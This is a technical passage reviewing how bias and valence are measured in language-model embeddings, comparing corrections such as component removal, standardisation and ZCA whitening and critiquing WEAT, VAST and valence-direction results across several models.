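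Neither test shows whether the removed components also hold some valence. A component can encode both grammar and valence, and removing it can still raise the VAST score if the noise it added to the cosine outweighed the valence. A more direct check would be to predict human pleasantness ratings from the removed components alone. Wolfe and Caliskan list the components' exact content as an open question.

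### Standardising each dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel prefer a correction that removes nothing. Standardisation subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies equally:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector's value in dimension *i*, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that dimension over a large text. In the four-word example, the vectors become (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The cosine between the two pleasant words rises from −.995 to 0, but not to the 1 reached by removing the component, because the irrelevant dimension still counts for half. In a 768-dimensional vector, it would count for only 1/768.

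They compared four corrections on four word-similarity tests, covering 4,577 word pairs. Standardisation worked best and improved the scores in every layer of GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, and in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest dimensions vary too much.

The simplest correction replaces each number in a vector with its rank within that vector. The largest entry, even if it is 180, then ranks only one place above the next largest. This correction requires no reference text, and it improved every layer of every model, though often by less than standardisation or nullification.

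With these corrections, the later layers agreed with human similarity judgements about as well as the middle ones. Timkey and van Schijndel infer that models preserve word meaning through to the top layer. The VAST scores only partly support this, since GPT-2's top layer reaches .76 after correction while layer 8 reaches .87.

Standardisation treats each dimension separately, so it cannot remove a dominant direction that runs across many dimensions. If a hundred dimensions rise and fall together, each can have a standard deviation of 1 while their shared variation still dominates the cosine similarity.

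### Whitening the whole space

Whitening deals with that case. Ono and colleagues use a version called zero-phase component analysis, or ZCA. It starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. Splitting this matrix into its principal components gives a matrix *U*, whose columns are the component directions, and a diagonal matrix Λ with their variances. The corrected vector is

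$$\vec z=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}(\vec x-\vec\mu)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average, expresses the vector in terms of the components, divides each component by roughly its standard deviation, and rotates the result back. Nullification sets the top components to zero, while whitening shrinks them to the same size as all the others. Of all the transformations that equalise the variance in this way, ZCA moves the vectors least on average, measured by squared distance.

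Whitening also enlarges weak components. It divides a component with a variance of 400 by 20, but multiplies one with a variance of .01 by about 10. The constant ε, which Ono and colleagues set to .001, limits this enlargement. For a component with a variance of .0001, it reduces the factor from 100 to about 30. If the weakest components are mostly noise, whitening amplifies that noise.

For language models, they estimated the average and the covariance matrix from up to 100,000 WikiText-103 sentences, once for each model, and then applied the resulting correction to the test words. A large sample is necessary because a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 distinct entries. The 399 Bellezza words would be too few, because 399 vectors can vary in at most 398 independent directions.

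Whitening reduced the average cosine between random vectors to between .001 and .040 in all seven models that Ono and colleagues tested. It is designed to do this, so a better test is whether the new cosines agree more closely with human judgements. For that test they used WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with similarity ratings. The entries are rank correlations before and after whitening, and the models are in order of anisotropy.

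| Model | Average cosine before | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | .997 | .263 → .620 | .097 → .411 | .428 → .596 |
| RoBERTa | .954 | .446 → .559 | .266 → .457 | .650 → .648 |
| BERT | .821 | .560 → .658 | .412 → .465 | .633 → .578 |
| GloVe | .192 | .477 → .586 | .297 → .380 | .560 → .599 |
| word2vec | .059 | .686 → .661 | .441 → .469 | .707 → .684 |

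Whitening helps GPT-2 most by a wide margin, raising its top layer from nearly useless on SimLex-999 to about the level of the static embeddings. Word2vec, already close to isotropic, barely changes. Whitening does not always help, since BERT improves on words but loses .055 on sentences. The two models with extra training on sentences also lose .055 and .034 on STS-B. For those two, Ono and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between WikiText-103 and the models' training text. Noise from the enlarged weak components could be another cause.

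The table also shows that the average cosine is a poor guide to quality. GloVe's vectors are far less anisotropic than BERT's, yet before whitening they do worse than BERT's on both word tests. (This GloVe model is smaller than the one Caliskan et al. used in 2017.) It is therefore worth checking a model's vectors against human ratings even when their average cosine is low.

GPT-2's whitened top layer still scores lower than VAST's layer 8 vectors, which scored .66 and .50 on the two word tests. The comparison is loose, because Ono and colleagues averaged over up to 20 sentences per word and VAST used one. Still, choosing a better layer may improve results as much as heavily correcting a bad one.

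### Choosing a correction without choosing the answer

| Correction | What happens to dominant directions | What the tester has to choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullification | Removes the top *k* | *k*, and the vectors used to find the components | May discard valence |
| Standardisation | Equalises single dimensions | Reference text | Misses directions that span many dimensions |
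| Ranks | Limits the effect of extreme values | Nothing | Often the smaller improvement |
| ZCA whitening | Shrinks them to the size of the rest | Reference text, ε | Enlarges weak, possibly noisy directions |

Ono and colleagues object to nullification because it discards information and requires choosing *k* for each model. Both objections are fair, but whitening requires choosing a reference text and ε instead, and they acknowledge that they did not test how much either choice affects the results. They also checked whitening against similarity ratings, not pleasantness ratings. The obvious next test would be to compute a VAST score on whitened vectors, which would measure both corrections on the same scale.

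The choice of vectors for finding the components deserves more care than it usually gets. Bellezza's list has many extremely pleasant and unpleasant words, so pleasantness is a major difference between them. If a tester found the components using only such a list, one of the top components could be valence, and nullification would remove the property under study. Using vectors from a large sample of ordinary text makes this less likely.

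A tester can most easily go wrong in choosing how many components to remove. Wolfe and Caliskan removed 8 at GPT-2's top layer, which doesn't look tuned because it matches the older rule of dividing the number of dimensions by 100. They removed 2 at layer 8 and 5 in XLNet, neither of which follows from the rule. To their credit, they plotted the top-layer scores for every number from 0 to 12. But someone who tried all of these at every layer would have 169 scores to pick from for each kind of sentence. Choosing the number on one half of the lexicon and reporting the score on the other half would keep a lucky choice from inflating the result.

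The risk is greater in bias tests, because there are no human ratings of the names to check the results against. Corrections do change measured bias, and Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that some effect sizes, especially for names, vary with the number of components removed (*k*). A tester who expects a certain bias could adjust *k* until it appears, then take its appearance as proof that the correction worked. It is safer to choose the correction using ordinary words before testing any groups, then report the bias results over a range of *k*. Ono and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected results alongside the corrected ones. A valence direction learned from the polar words avoids the problem because it needs no such correction.

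Even a correction fixed in advance can affect groups unequally. The top components that Mu and Viswanath studied track word frequency, which differs between groups of names. Removing those components may take out a frequency difference that looked like a difference in pleasantness, but it may also take out real associations that lie in the same directions. A higher VAST score on ordinary words doesn't show which of these was removed from the names.

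## What the bias tests show before and after correction

Wolfe and Caliskan ran the ten standard WEATs on GPT-2's top layer twice, once on the raw vectors and once after removing eight components. They placed each word in the bleached sentence "This is WORD". In eight of the ten tests, the correction raised the effect size, moving it towards the bias that psychologists find in people. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the components that hide word meaning in this layer also hide social bias, and they think this helps explain why other researchers had found bias in the text GPT-2 writes.

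A rise in effect size doesn't necessarily mean that the model shows the bias. An effect size that rises from −.8 to −.2 is more stereotype-congruent than before, but it still runs opposite to the stereotype. Wolfe and Caliskan plotted the ten pairs of effect sizes in a bar chart without numerical values, and their text does not name the two tests whose effect sizes did not rise.

In VAST's best setting on GPT-2, three of the ten effects probably still pointed the wrong way or were too weak to count. A later paper by Hodel and colleagues lists an F1 score of .82 for how well VAST detects the ten human biases in that setting. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of biases detected. Finding seven of the ten with no false alarms gives 2 × .7 / 1.7, or .82, and finding eight gives .89.

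The rise in eight of the ten effects is also limited evidence that the correction works. If each effect were as likely to fall as to rise, eight or more would rise about 5.5% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the tests overlap. For example, two of the three race tests use the same names, and the tests on flowers and weapons use the same attribute words. The rise in the VAST score is much better evidence, since it comes from 399 words with independent human ratings.

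Those are ordinary words, but the effects for names depend on how many components are removed. Five of the ten tests use first names, including all four that measure how pleasant a social group is, so this caveat applies to the results people care about most.

### Seven models before and after whitening

Ono and colleagues ran the same ten tests on seven models, before and after whitening, and reported every effect size. Two of the models are static embeddings. The other five are BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa further trained on sentences, all measured at the top layer. For these five, they collected up to 20 Wikipedia sentences containing each word, averaged the vectors of the word's pieces within each sentence, and then averaged across sentences.

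Of the 70 results, 48 kept their status as significant or non-significant after correction, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The number of significant results therefore fell only from 44 to 42, although nearly a third of the individual results changed status. As Ono and colleagues point out, crowded vectors can lead a test to understate bias as well as overstate it, so an uncorrected result is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

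They also count seven results that stayed significant but shifted by more than .5, for a total of 29 results with a change of status or a large shift. Their own table shows that this total is too low, because it omits six results that shifted by more than .5 but were not significant before or after correction. Two of these are GPT-2's tests on mathematics and science, which went from −.58 to .69 and from −.54 to .81. Including all six brings the total to 35, or half of all the results.

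A change of status can also make a small shift look important. In the sentence-trained BERT, the first race effect fell from .50 to .32 and lost significance, while the GPT-2 reversals just mentioned count as "stable". Some of the largest swings come from very short word lists. The disease test, with only six words in each target group, went from −.01 to 1.55 in GPT-2 but from 1.12 to −.78 in the sentence-trained RoBERTa.

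A model's anisotropy (how tightly its vectors cluster together) poorly predicts how many of its results will change after correction. GPT-2 and BERT each changed status on five tests. RoBERTa is more anisotropic than BERT but changed on only one, as did GloVe. Word2vec, the least anisotropic of the seven models, changed on three.

The table gives the effect sizes before and after whitening for the tests on flowers, weapons and race. A dagger marks a *p*-value below .05.

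| Model | Flowers, insects | Instruments, weapons | Race (test 3) | Race (test 4) | Race (test 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.17† → 1.18† | 1.30† → 1.16† | 0.95† → 0.24 | 1.32† → 0.81† | 1.32† → 0.81† |
| word2vec | 1.54† → 1.32† | 1.63† → 1.03† | 0.67† → 0.22 | 1.31† → 0.78† | 1.31† → 0.78† |
| GPT-2 | 0.25 → 1.13† | −0.87 → 1.05† | 1.24† → 0.57† | 0.94† → −0.33 | 0.91† → −0.27 |
| BERT | 0.69† → 1.10† | 0.34 → 1.11† | 0.55† → −0.30 | 1.19† → 0.31 | 1.18† → 0.41 |
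| RoBERTa | 0.87† → 1.26† | 0.11 → 0.81† | 0.48† → 0.60† | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.54 |
| Sentence-trained BERT | 1.18† → 1.26† | 1.25† → 1.34† | 0.50† → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.46 |
| Sentence-trained RoBERTa | 1.23† → 1.23† | 1.47† → 0.15 | 0.73† → 0.93† | 0.86† → 1.07† | 0.65† → 1.04† |

The last two columns look suspiciously alike. Tests 4 and 5 use the same names but should use different attribute lists, of 25 and 8 words. Yet in both static models their effect sizes match to two decimals, before and after whitening. In 2017, Caliskan and her co-authors got different effect sizes for these tests with word2vec, 1.24 and .72. The two studies seem to have used the same vectors, because their results agree to two decimals on flowers, weapons, careers and mathematics. They disagree on the age test, which should also use the eight-word lists and gave −.08 in 2017 but .72 in 2026.

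The most likely explanation is that Ono and colleagues used one attribute list where the standard set has two. If so, they have two distinct race tests, not three, and race would account for 6 of 10 lost results instead of 8 of 12, which is still most of them.

### Flowers and weapons as a check on the method

There is no doubt how people respond to the tests on flowers and weapons, so these tests can serve as a check here, as they did for CEAT. If a set of vectors fails either test, its results on names deserve little weight.

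GPT-2's uncorrected vectors fail both tests. The flower effect is a non-significant .25, and the weapon effect of −.87 is in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues record the weapon result as non-significant only because their test is one-sided (*p* = .9993). The race effect of 1.24 comes from the same vectors, so it is not a credible measure of racial bias, even though it is large, highly significant and in the expected direction.

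After whitening, GPT-2 passes both checks, with effects of 1.13 and 1.05. The first race effect drops to .57, and the other two fall slightly below zero. BERT and RoBERTa, which passed only the flower test before whitening, now pass both the flower and weapon tests. All three race effects lose significance in BERT but grow slightly in RoBERTa, to between .51 and .60.

Only the first of RoBERTa's three race effects is significant, both before and after whitening, although Ono and colleagues describe the model as keeping its significance throughout the race tests. The three whitened effects are almost the same size, but the first test has 32 names in each group and the others have 16, so an effect of about .5 is significant only in the first. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that bias is present in one test and absent in the other two.

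The check can also show that whitening made a model's results less reliable. The sentence-trained RoBERTa passed both tests before the correction, but whitening reduced its effect on the weapons and instruments test from 1.47 to .15. Whitening also raised its race effects to about 1, but those figures come from vectors that no longer separate weapons from instruments. The uncorrected race effects of .65 to .86 are better evidence about this model.

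A tester could make it a rule to use whichever version of a model passes both checks. Under this rule, the tester would use the whitened vectors for GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, and the uncorrected ones for the sentence-trained RoBERTa. The 12 race effects in those versions range from −.33 to .86, and five are significant. These mixed results don't support a general claim that language models do, or do not, place European-American names nearer to pleasant words.

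In the other three models, the versions with and without whitening both pass, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. The choice still matters a great deal, because whitening reduces the first race effect in word2vec from .67 to .22.

### Why two studies disagree about race in GPT-2

Whitening lowered GPT-2's effects on four of the ten tests: the three on race and, slightly, the one on age (from 1.25 to 1.15). These are the only four tests that measure the pleasantness of a social group. The effects on the other six rose.

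In VAST's experiment on the same layer of the same model, all but two of the ten effects rose. So at least two of the four social-group effects, including at least one race effect, must have risen there and fallen in Ono and colleagues' results. This is enough to show that the two studies disagree, even without exact figures for VAST.

One difference is that "This is Jamal" adds almost no context to the name, while an average over Wikipedia sentences also reflects what is written there about people called Jamal, who may be mostly athletes or politicians. GPT-2's top layer picks up a lot of this context. Rare names may have fewer than 20 sentences, which makes their averages noisier.

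Earlier results suggest that the choice of sentences matters a great deal. Without correction, Guo and Caliskan's Reddit sentences gave race effects of about −.2 in this layer, more than 1.1 below Ono and colleagues' uncorrected figures on every test. The two studies differ by only .11 on flowers and insects. Names seem far more sensitive than ordinary words to where the sentences come from, although the studies also differ in whether they average each word's vectors before running the test.

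Removing eight components leaves the remaining directions at their original strength, while whitening makes all directions about equally strong. If all the vectors have the same length, the difference between two groups' average associations is a sum over directions. Each direction contributes the gap between the two groups of names multiplied by the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant words. The two corrections weight these contributions differently, which could reverse a result.

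Suppose that, after the eight components are gone, only two directions matter:

| Direction | Standard deviation | Gap between names | Gap between pleasant and unpleasant words | Contribution before whitening | Contribution after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Weak | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | 3 | −0.96 |

Whitening divides both gaps in the strong direction by 10, so their product shrinks by a factor of 100. The names and words are the same, but the first group now lies nearer to the unpleasant words. Neither result is obviously right, because the strong direction might encode most of what the model has learned about these names, or something irrelevant that happens to separate the lists.

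Split names add a complication, because Ono and colleagues average a name's pieces, which works less well in GPT-2 than using the last piece.

Neither study changed one of these choices at a time, so how much each contributes is still unknown. A small experiment could measure this by running the three race tests on both kinds of sentence, each with no correction, with eight components removed, and with whitening, using the same code and the same rule for split names. So far, the sentences seem to be the larger cause, since changing them moved the uncorrected race effects by more than whitening did in most of the models.

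The disagreement is troubling because both methods had passed a check on ordinary words, so a tester who had seen only one of the studies would have had good reason to trust it.

### Why the race tests have no such check

VAST's lexica have human ratings for words like "vomit" but not for first names. Collecting ratings for names would not solve the problem, because people may not want to report how they feel about a name that signals race.

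The IAT indicates only the direction of bias to expect in a language model. The model learns from text, so its associations may be weaker or stronger than those of any group of test-takers, or may hold only for some names. Hodel and colleagues note that the true size of a model's associations is unknown, which makes any method of measuring them hard to validate. They deal with this partly by comparing the results with the human biases, and they count it as a success when a method finds all ten.

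That is a reasonable standard for flowers and weapons, but using it for race comes close to assuming the bias the test is meant to detect. A method that exaggerated every stereotype would get a perfect score, while one that correctly found no bias in a model would score lower. The same objection applies to treating "eight of ten effects became more stereotype-congruent" as evidence that a correction has revealed a model's true biases.

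Another way to validate a race WEAT is to compare it with an outside measure of prejudice, much as Caliskan and her colleagues compared the gender associations of occupations with employment statistics. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) did this for US metropolitan areas in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They computed a race WEAT from each area's social media posts, and the results correlated strongly with several measures of racial hostility, even after they controlled for the areas' social and demographic make-up. At first sight, this correlation validates the race WEAT.

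But the prediction worked only because of how often the names appeared in the text. A WEAT can therefore track real differences in prejudice between places without measuring what its formula is supposed to measure, which is how pleasant the words around the names are. The result comes from embeddings of regional text, so it doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2, but it shows that agreement with an outside measure doesn't validate the test unless the tester also rules out frequency.

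Frequency may also partly explain why race effects shrink so often under whitening, since whitening weakens the components that track frequency. This would fit the results for GloVe and word2vec, where every race effect shrank, but it fits RoBERTa poorly because its race effects grew. Ono and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Rerunning the tests on names matched for frequency would help check this, because any shrinkage caused by frequency should then largely disappear.

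Until someone does this, a race effect that disappears after whitening isn't evidence that the model is unbiased. Ono and colleagues warn against that reading, and against developers citing only the effects that disappear.

### What one effect size hides

All these comparisons rest on a single number per test, and that number can describe quite different situations. The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), which Robert Wolfe published with Hiniker and Howe in 2024, breaks a WEAT into three levels:

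1. The usual WEAT effect size.
2. A separate effect size for each target group, which compares its similarity to the two sets of attributes.
3. The average cosine, with its standard deviation, for each of the four pairs of target and attribute lists.

The 2017 GloVe results show why the lower levels are useful. The tests on instruments and weapons (1.53) and on young and old people's names (1.21) both gave large effects, but the underlying associations differ. Instruments lie nearer to the pleasant words and weapons nearer to the unpleasant ones. Young and old people's names both lie nearer to the pleasant words, the young ones more so. The vectors therefore do not associate old people's names with unpleasantness, despite the large effect.

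The third level also reveals anisotropy. In GPT-2's top layer, all four averages would be close to 1, with tiny standard deviations, which the effect size alone does not show. Ono and colleagues credit ML-EAT with identifying models whose cosines are unreliable, but note that it does not correct them. ML-EAT would work well with whitening, which is one possible remedy.

Neither Ono and colleagues nor Wolfe and Caliskan show how much each group of words contributes to their bias results. When GPT-2's weapon effect goes from −.87 to 1.05, we can't tell whether the instruments moved towards the pleasant words, the weapons moved away from them, or both. The distinction matters more for the race tests, where an effect could grow because European-American names became more pleasant while African-American names stayed where they were, or because African-American names moved towards "filth" and "murder".

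The second level has its own weakness, which corrections make worse. Saying that a group lies "nearer to the unpleasant words" assumes that an association of zero is neutral, but subtracting the average vector moves the zero. Suppose young people's names have an average association of .10, old people's names have .04, and the average vector has .07. Ignoring changes in length, subtracting that vector lowers every word's association by .07, so the young names now have .03 and the old names −.03. The gap is still .06, but the old names have gone from pleasant to unpleasant without any change in the model.

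Whether old people's names count as pleasant therefore depends on the comparison. Before the subtraction, they are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but after it, they are less pleasant than the average vector. Both can be true of the same model, so a tester who makes a claim about one group has to state which comparison they are using. They could make the claim easier to interpret by also reporting the average association of a large sample of ordinary words.

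## Learning a valence direction and reading it from the word "person"

In the tests described so far, the surrounding sentence was mostly a nuisance because it changed the vector of the word that researchers wanted to measure. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) measured that change instead. They put group words such as "transgender" or "affluent" before the neutral word "person" and measured how far each one moved the vector of "person" towards pleasant or unpleasant. They measured this movement along a valence direction, a line through the embedding space that they learned from the polar words. The method therefore needs neither cosine similarity nor the removal of dominant directions. It also reduces the problem of split words, because the test always uses the vector of "person", a common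 word that models are unlikely to split.

### Learning the direction

The researchers fed each of the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant polar words to the model alone, after the marker that opens an input. (The marker takes up the first position, where vectors behave oddly in GPT-2.) They then trained a support vector classifier (SVC), which looks for the flat boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. With $y_i=1$ for a pleasant word and $y_i=-1$ for an unpleasant one, the basic version finds the vector $\vec u$ and the offset *b* that

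$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\lVert\vec u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(\vec u\cdot\vec x_i+b)\ge 1 \text{ for every word } i.$$

The gap is $2/\lVert\vec u\rVert$ wide, so the shortest $\vec u$ gives the widest gap. This vector points straight across the boundary, from the unpleasant side to the pleasant side, and serves as the valence direction. The valence of any other vector $\vec v$ is its projection onto that direction:

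$$S(\vec v,\vec u)=\frac{\vec v\cdot\vec u}{\vec u\cdot\vec u}$$

The usual formula for the length of a projection divides by $\lVert\vec u\rVert$ instead of its square. This difference only rescales the values, so it doesn't affect correlations or effect sizes.

The earlier four-word example shows why this can work where cosine fails. The pleasant words had the vectors (120, 1) and (80, 1), the unpleasant ones had (120, −1) and (80, −1), and the large first number was irrelevant to valence. The gap between the two groups is widest along the second number, so the SVC returns the direction (0, 1). The projections are then 1, 1, −1 and −1, which correctly separate the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones.

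A large irrelevant dimension can still skew the classifier if it happens to differ between the two lists. If the pleasant words were (120, 1) and (100, 1) and the unpleasant ones (80, −1) and (60, −1), the learned direction would weight the first number ten times as heavily as the second. With only 50 training words, such a difference could well arise by chance, so the direction needs to be checked against human ratings.

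### Agreement with human ratings

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues projected the 399 words of the Bellezza lexicon onto the valence direction at every layer and correlated the results with the human ratings. They compared this method with the ordinary cosine-based score in five models: a GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters (smaller than the one in VAST), RoBERTa, XLNet, the encoder half of T5, and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. These are the correlations in the top layer.

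| Model | Cosine similarity | Valence direction |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | .78 | .83 |
| GPT-Neo | .56 | .81 |
| XLNet | .39 | .74 |
| ALBERT | .53 | .73 |
| RoBERTa | .33 | .48 |

In GPT-Neo, the scores account for 65% of the variation in human ratings, up from 31%. The advantage is mostly in the upper layers, where anisotropy is most damaging. In GPT-Neo's first four layers above the input, the two methods are within .02 of each other. XLNet's .74 is close to the .76 that VAST reached in the same layer by removing five components, so the main benefit over nullification may be not having to choose how many components to remove.

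These scores are probably somewhat too high because the lexicon still includes the polar words, which are the classifier's training data. VAST's lexicon also includes them, but the overlap had little effect there. A flat boundary in 768 dimensions can almost always separate 50 points, whatever their labels, so the classifier would almost always classify the polar words correctly even if the vectors contained no valence.

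By a rough calculation, if the vectors were pure noise that varied equally in all 768 dimensions, and the polar words' ratings lay 1.2 standard deviations from the average, the polar words alone would produce a correlation of about .35 over the whole lexicon. Real vectors vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers the figure. The effect is still too large to ignore in RoBERTa, where the improvement over cosine similarity is only .15, but it can't explain the .81 in GPT-Neo. Rescoring only the other 349 words would settle the question and take little computation.

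### Twelve pairs and 4,096 sentences

Each phrase in the bias test contains one word from each of twelve pairs of opposing words, always in the same order. One example is "a young thin tall smart educated literate affluent white heterosexual Christian cisgender male person". The pairs produce 2¹², or 4,096, phrases. As in VAST's templates, the word of interest, "person", comes last. The researchers took its vector from the top layer, where context has the most influence.

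Each word appears in half of the phrases. To compare "cisgender" with "transgender", the researchers took the 2,048 vectors of "person" from phrases with the first word (*A*) and the 2,048 from otherwise identical phrases with the second (*B*):

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\vec a\in A}S(\vec a,\vec u)-\operatorname{mean}_{\vec b\in B}S(\vec b,\vec u)}{\operatorname{std}_{\vec x\in A\cup B}S(\vec x,\vec u)}$$

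A positive *d* means that the first word makes "person" more pleasant. The researchers count this as the stereotype-congruent direction for every pair. The frequency column gives the ratio of the first word's appearances to the second's in Google's corpus of English books.

| Pair | Frequency ratio | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, old | 0.59 | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 | −0.04 |
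| Thin, fat | 1.40 | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Tall, short | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Smart, stupid | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Educated, ignorant | 1.70 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Literate, illiterate | 0.85 | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Affluent, destitute | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
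| White, black | 1.30 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Christian, Muslim | 14.36 | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Cisgender, transgender | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Male, female | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Only two of the twelve pairs have the same sign in all five models. "Cisgender" makes "person" more pleasant than "transgender" does, and "heterosexual" makes it more pleasant than "homosexual" does. The pairs for age, race, religion and sex change sign from model to model, so a conclusion about these biases in language models would depend on which model was tested. For example, "young" makes "person" much more pleasant than "old" does in GPT-Neo, but much less pleasant in ALBERT and XLNet.

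Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues single out gender identity, social class and sexual orientation as the strongest biases. They were surprised that men score as slightly more pleasant than women in three models, since psychologists usually find the opposite, and they suggest that hostile descriptions of women in the training text may be responsible. T5 has by far the largest effect for this pair, and it favours women. In GPT-Neo, "white" scores as less pleasant than "black". The researchers suggest that English speakers treat white as the default and seldom mention it, so "a white person" is an unusual phrase. But people also seldom mention that someone is heterosexual or cisgender, and those words score as more pleasant than their counterparts.

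### A check on the word "person"

Three of the pairs can act as controls, much as flowers and weapons did in WEAT. "Stupid", "ignorant" and "destitute" are themselves unpleasant words, so in a working test they should make "person" less pleasant. This effect appears for all three words in GPT-Neo (.56, .92 and 1.10) but for none in T5 (−.01, −.22 and −.03), even though T5's valence direction agrees best with human ratings.

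The validation and the bias test therefore measure different things. The validation projects the word itself, so a good score for T5 means that the vector for "stupid" has the right valence. The bias test works only if that valence also reaches the vector for "person" several words later, and in T5 it apparently doesn't. A better validation would place ordinary rated adjectives before the noun, as in "a gentle person" and "a cruel person", and correlate the valence of "person" with the adjectives' ratings. Until someone does this, GPT-Neo's results deserve the most weight, and T5's, including its −.93 for men and women, deserve the least.

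The same three pairs provide little evidence about prejudice. The researchers chose "ignorant" instead of "uneducated" because "uneducated" is about ten times rarer than "educated". But "ignorant" is an insult, so a negative valence score for it doesn't show bias against people who left school early. The unpleasant polar words also include "poverty", which is nearly a synonym for destitution, so the social-class effect is partly built into the direction.

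### What an effect size means in this design

Each pair's effect size depends on the other eleven pairs. Every pair splits the same 4,096 phrases in half, so all twelve tests of a model divide by the same standard deviation. If a pair moves the projection of "person" up or down by *a*, it adds *a*² to the variance of the projections, and its effect size *d* is 2*a* divided by their standard deviation. So *d*²/4 is the pair's share of the variance, and the twelve shares can't add up to more than 100%.

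By this calculation, RoBERTa's effect of 1.22 for gender identity means that the choice between "cisgender" and "transgender" accounts for 37% of the variation in the model's projections. Like any *d*, this effect can be large even when "person" moves only a little. Reporting the shift as a fraction of the distance between the average pleasant and average unpleasant polar word would show how far "person" moved.

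RoBERTa's large effects are also doubtful because its valence direction accounts for only 23% of the variation in human ratings, even with the polar words included. Most of what the direction measures is therefore something other than pleasantness, and any of that could separate "cisgender" from "transgender". This effect and the −.63 for religion could both be real, but the direction is too unreliable to be confident of either.

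The shares add up to 87% for GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, 82% for ALBERT, 48% for XLNet and 39% for T5. The experiment has no randomness, so the remainder must come from combinations of words, where one word's effect depends on which others are present. In XLNet and T5, combinations matter more than all twelve separate effects together. The study's title refers to an intersectional context, but its twelve tests average over these combinations. The researchers acknowledge that they assess categories one at a time and note that the method could be extended to longer descriptions, but their 4,096 projections already contain the data needed to study combinations.

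The shared denominator also weakens the study's support for an earlier finding that larger and better models are more biased. The researchers base this support on GPT-Neo, the largest of the five models, which has six effects of at least .50, the most of any model. But ALBERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same total, with more of it in one pair. Three of GPT-Neo's six effects are for "stupid", "ignorant" and "destitute", where a better model ought to show a larger gap.

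### Tiny *p*-values from near-identical sentences

Of the 60 results in the table, 52 are significant, many with *p*-values below 10⁻³⁰. With 2,048 phrases on each side, an effect as small as .05 is enough for significance. Eight of the twelve pairs have significant effects in both directions, depending on the model.

Like SEAT's, these *p*-values treat closely related phrases as independent, although any two matched phrases differ by only one word. The 4,096 phrases are also every possible combination of the same 24 words, not a sample from a larger set. Each group is represented by one word, whereas the standard race tests use 16 or 32 names per group. However many phrases are used, "homosexual" is an imperfect stand-in for gay people, because many writers now avoid the word and it may be more common in clinical or hostile text than "gay" is. Repeating the test with several words for each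 group would be far more informative than any *p*-value.

A value of 10⁻³⁰ can't come from counting shuffles either, because that would take more than 10³⁰ of them. It must come from a curve fitted to far fewer shuffles. A more useful summary would be the share of the 2,048 matched pairs in which "person" scores as more pleasant with the first word than with the second. A share of 95% for "heterosexual" would mean that the effect hardly depends on the other words in the phrase, while 60% would mean that it depends on them a great deal.

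### Word frequency and word order

The researchers tried to choose opposing words that are about equally common, because models represent rare words less well. In nine of the twelve pairs, neither word is more than twice as common as the other. In the other three, "short" is about eight times as common as "tall", "Christian" is 14 times as common as "Muslim", and "transgender" is 20 times as common as "cisgender".

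Gender identity therefore has both the largest average effect and the largest imbalance in frequency. A simple tendency for rare words to look unpleasant can't explain the effect, because it would make "cisgender" the less pleasant word. The more likely problem is that "cisgender" was so rare in some models' training data that they learned almost nothing about its meaning, so the test compares "transgender" with something close to a blank. "Transgender" could then look unpleasant because it often appears in text about violence and discrimination, or because of hostility towards transgender people, and a positive *d* is consistent with either. The sexual orientation pair is much better balanced, with a ratio of .64, so its consistent sign is stronger evidence despite the smaller average effect.

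Every phrase uses the same word order, chosen to sound as natural as possible. Testing every order would take about two trillion phrases. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that words at the start of the phrase or next to "person" may have the most influence, and they concede that nobody describes people with twelve adjectives in a row. A quarter of the phrases also contradict themselves by describing the person as both "educated" and "illiterate".

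### The most and least pleasant phrases in GPT-Neo

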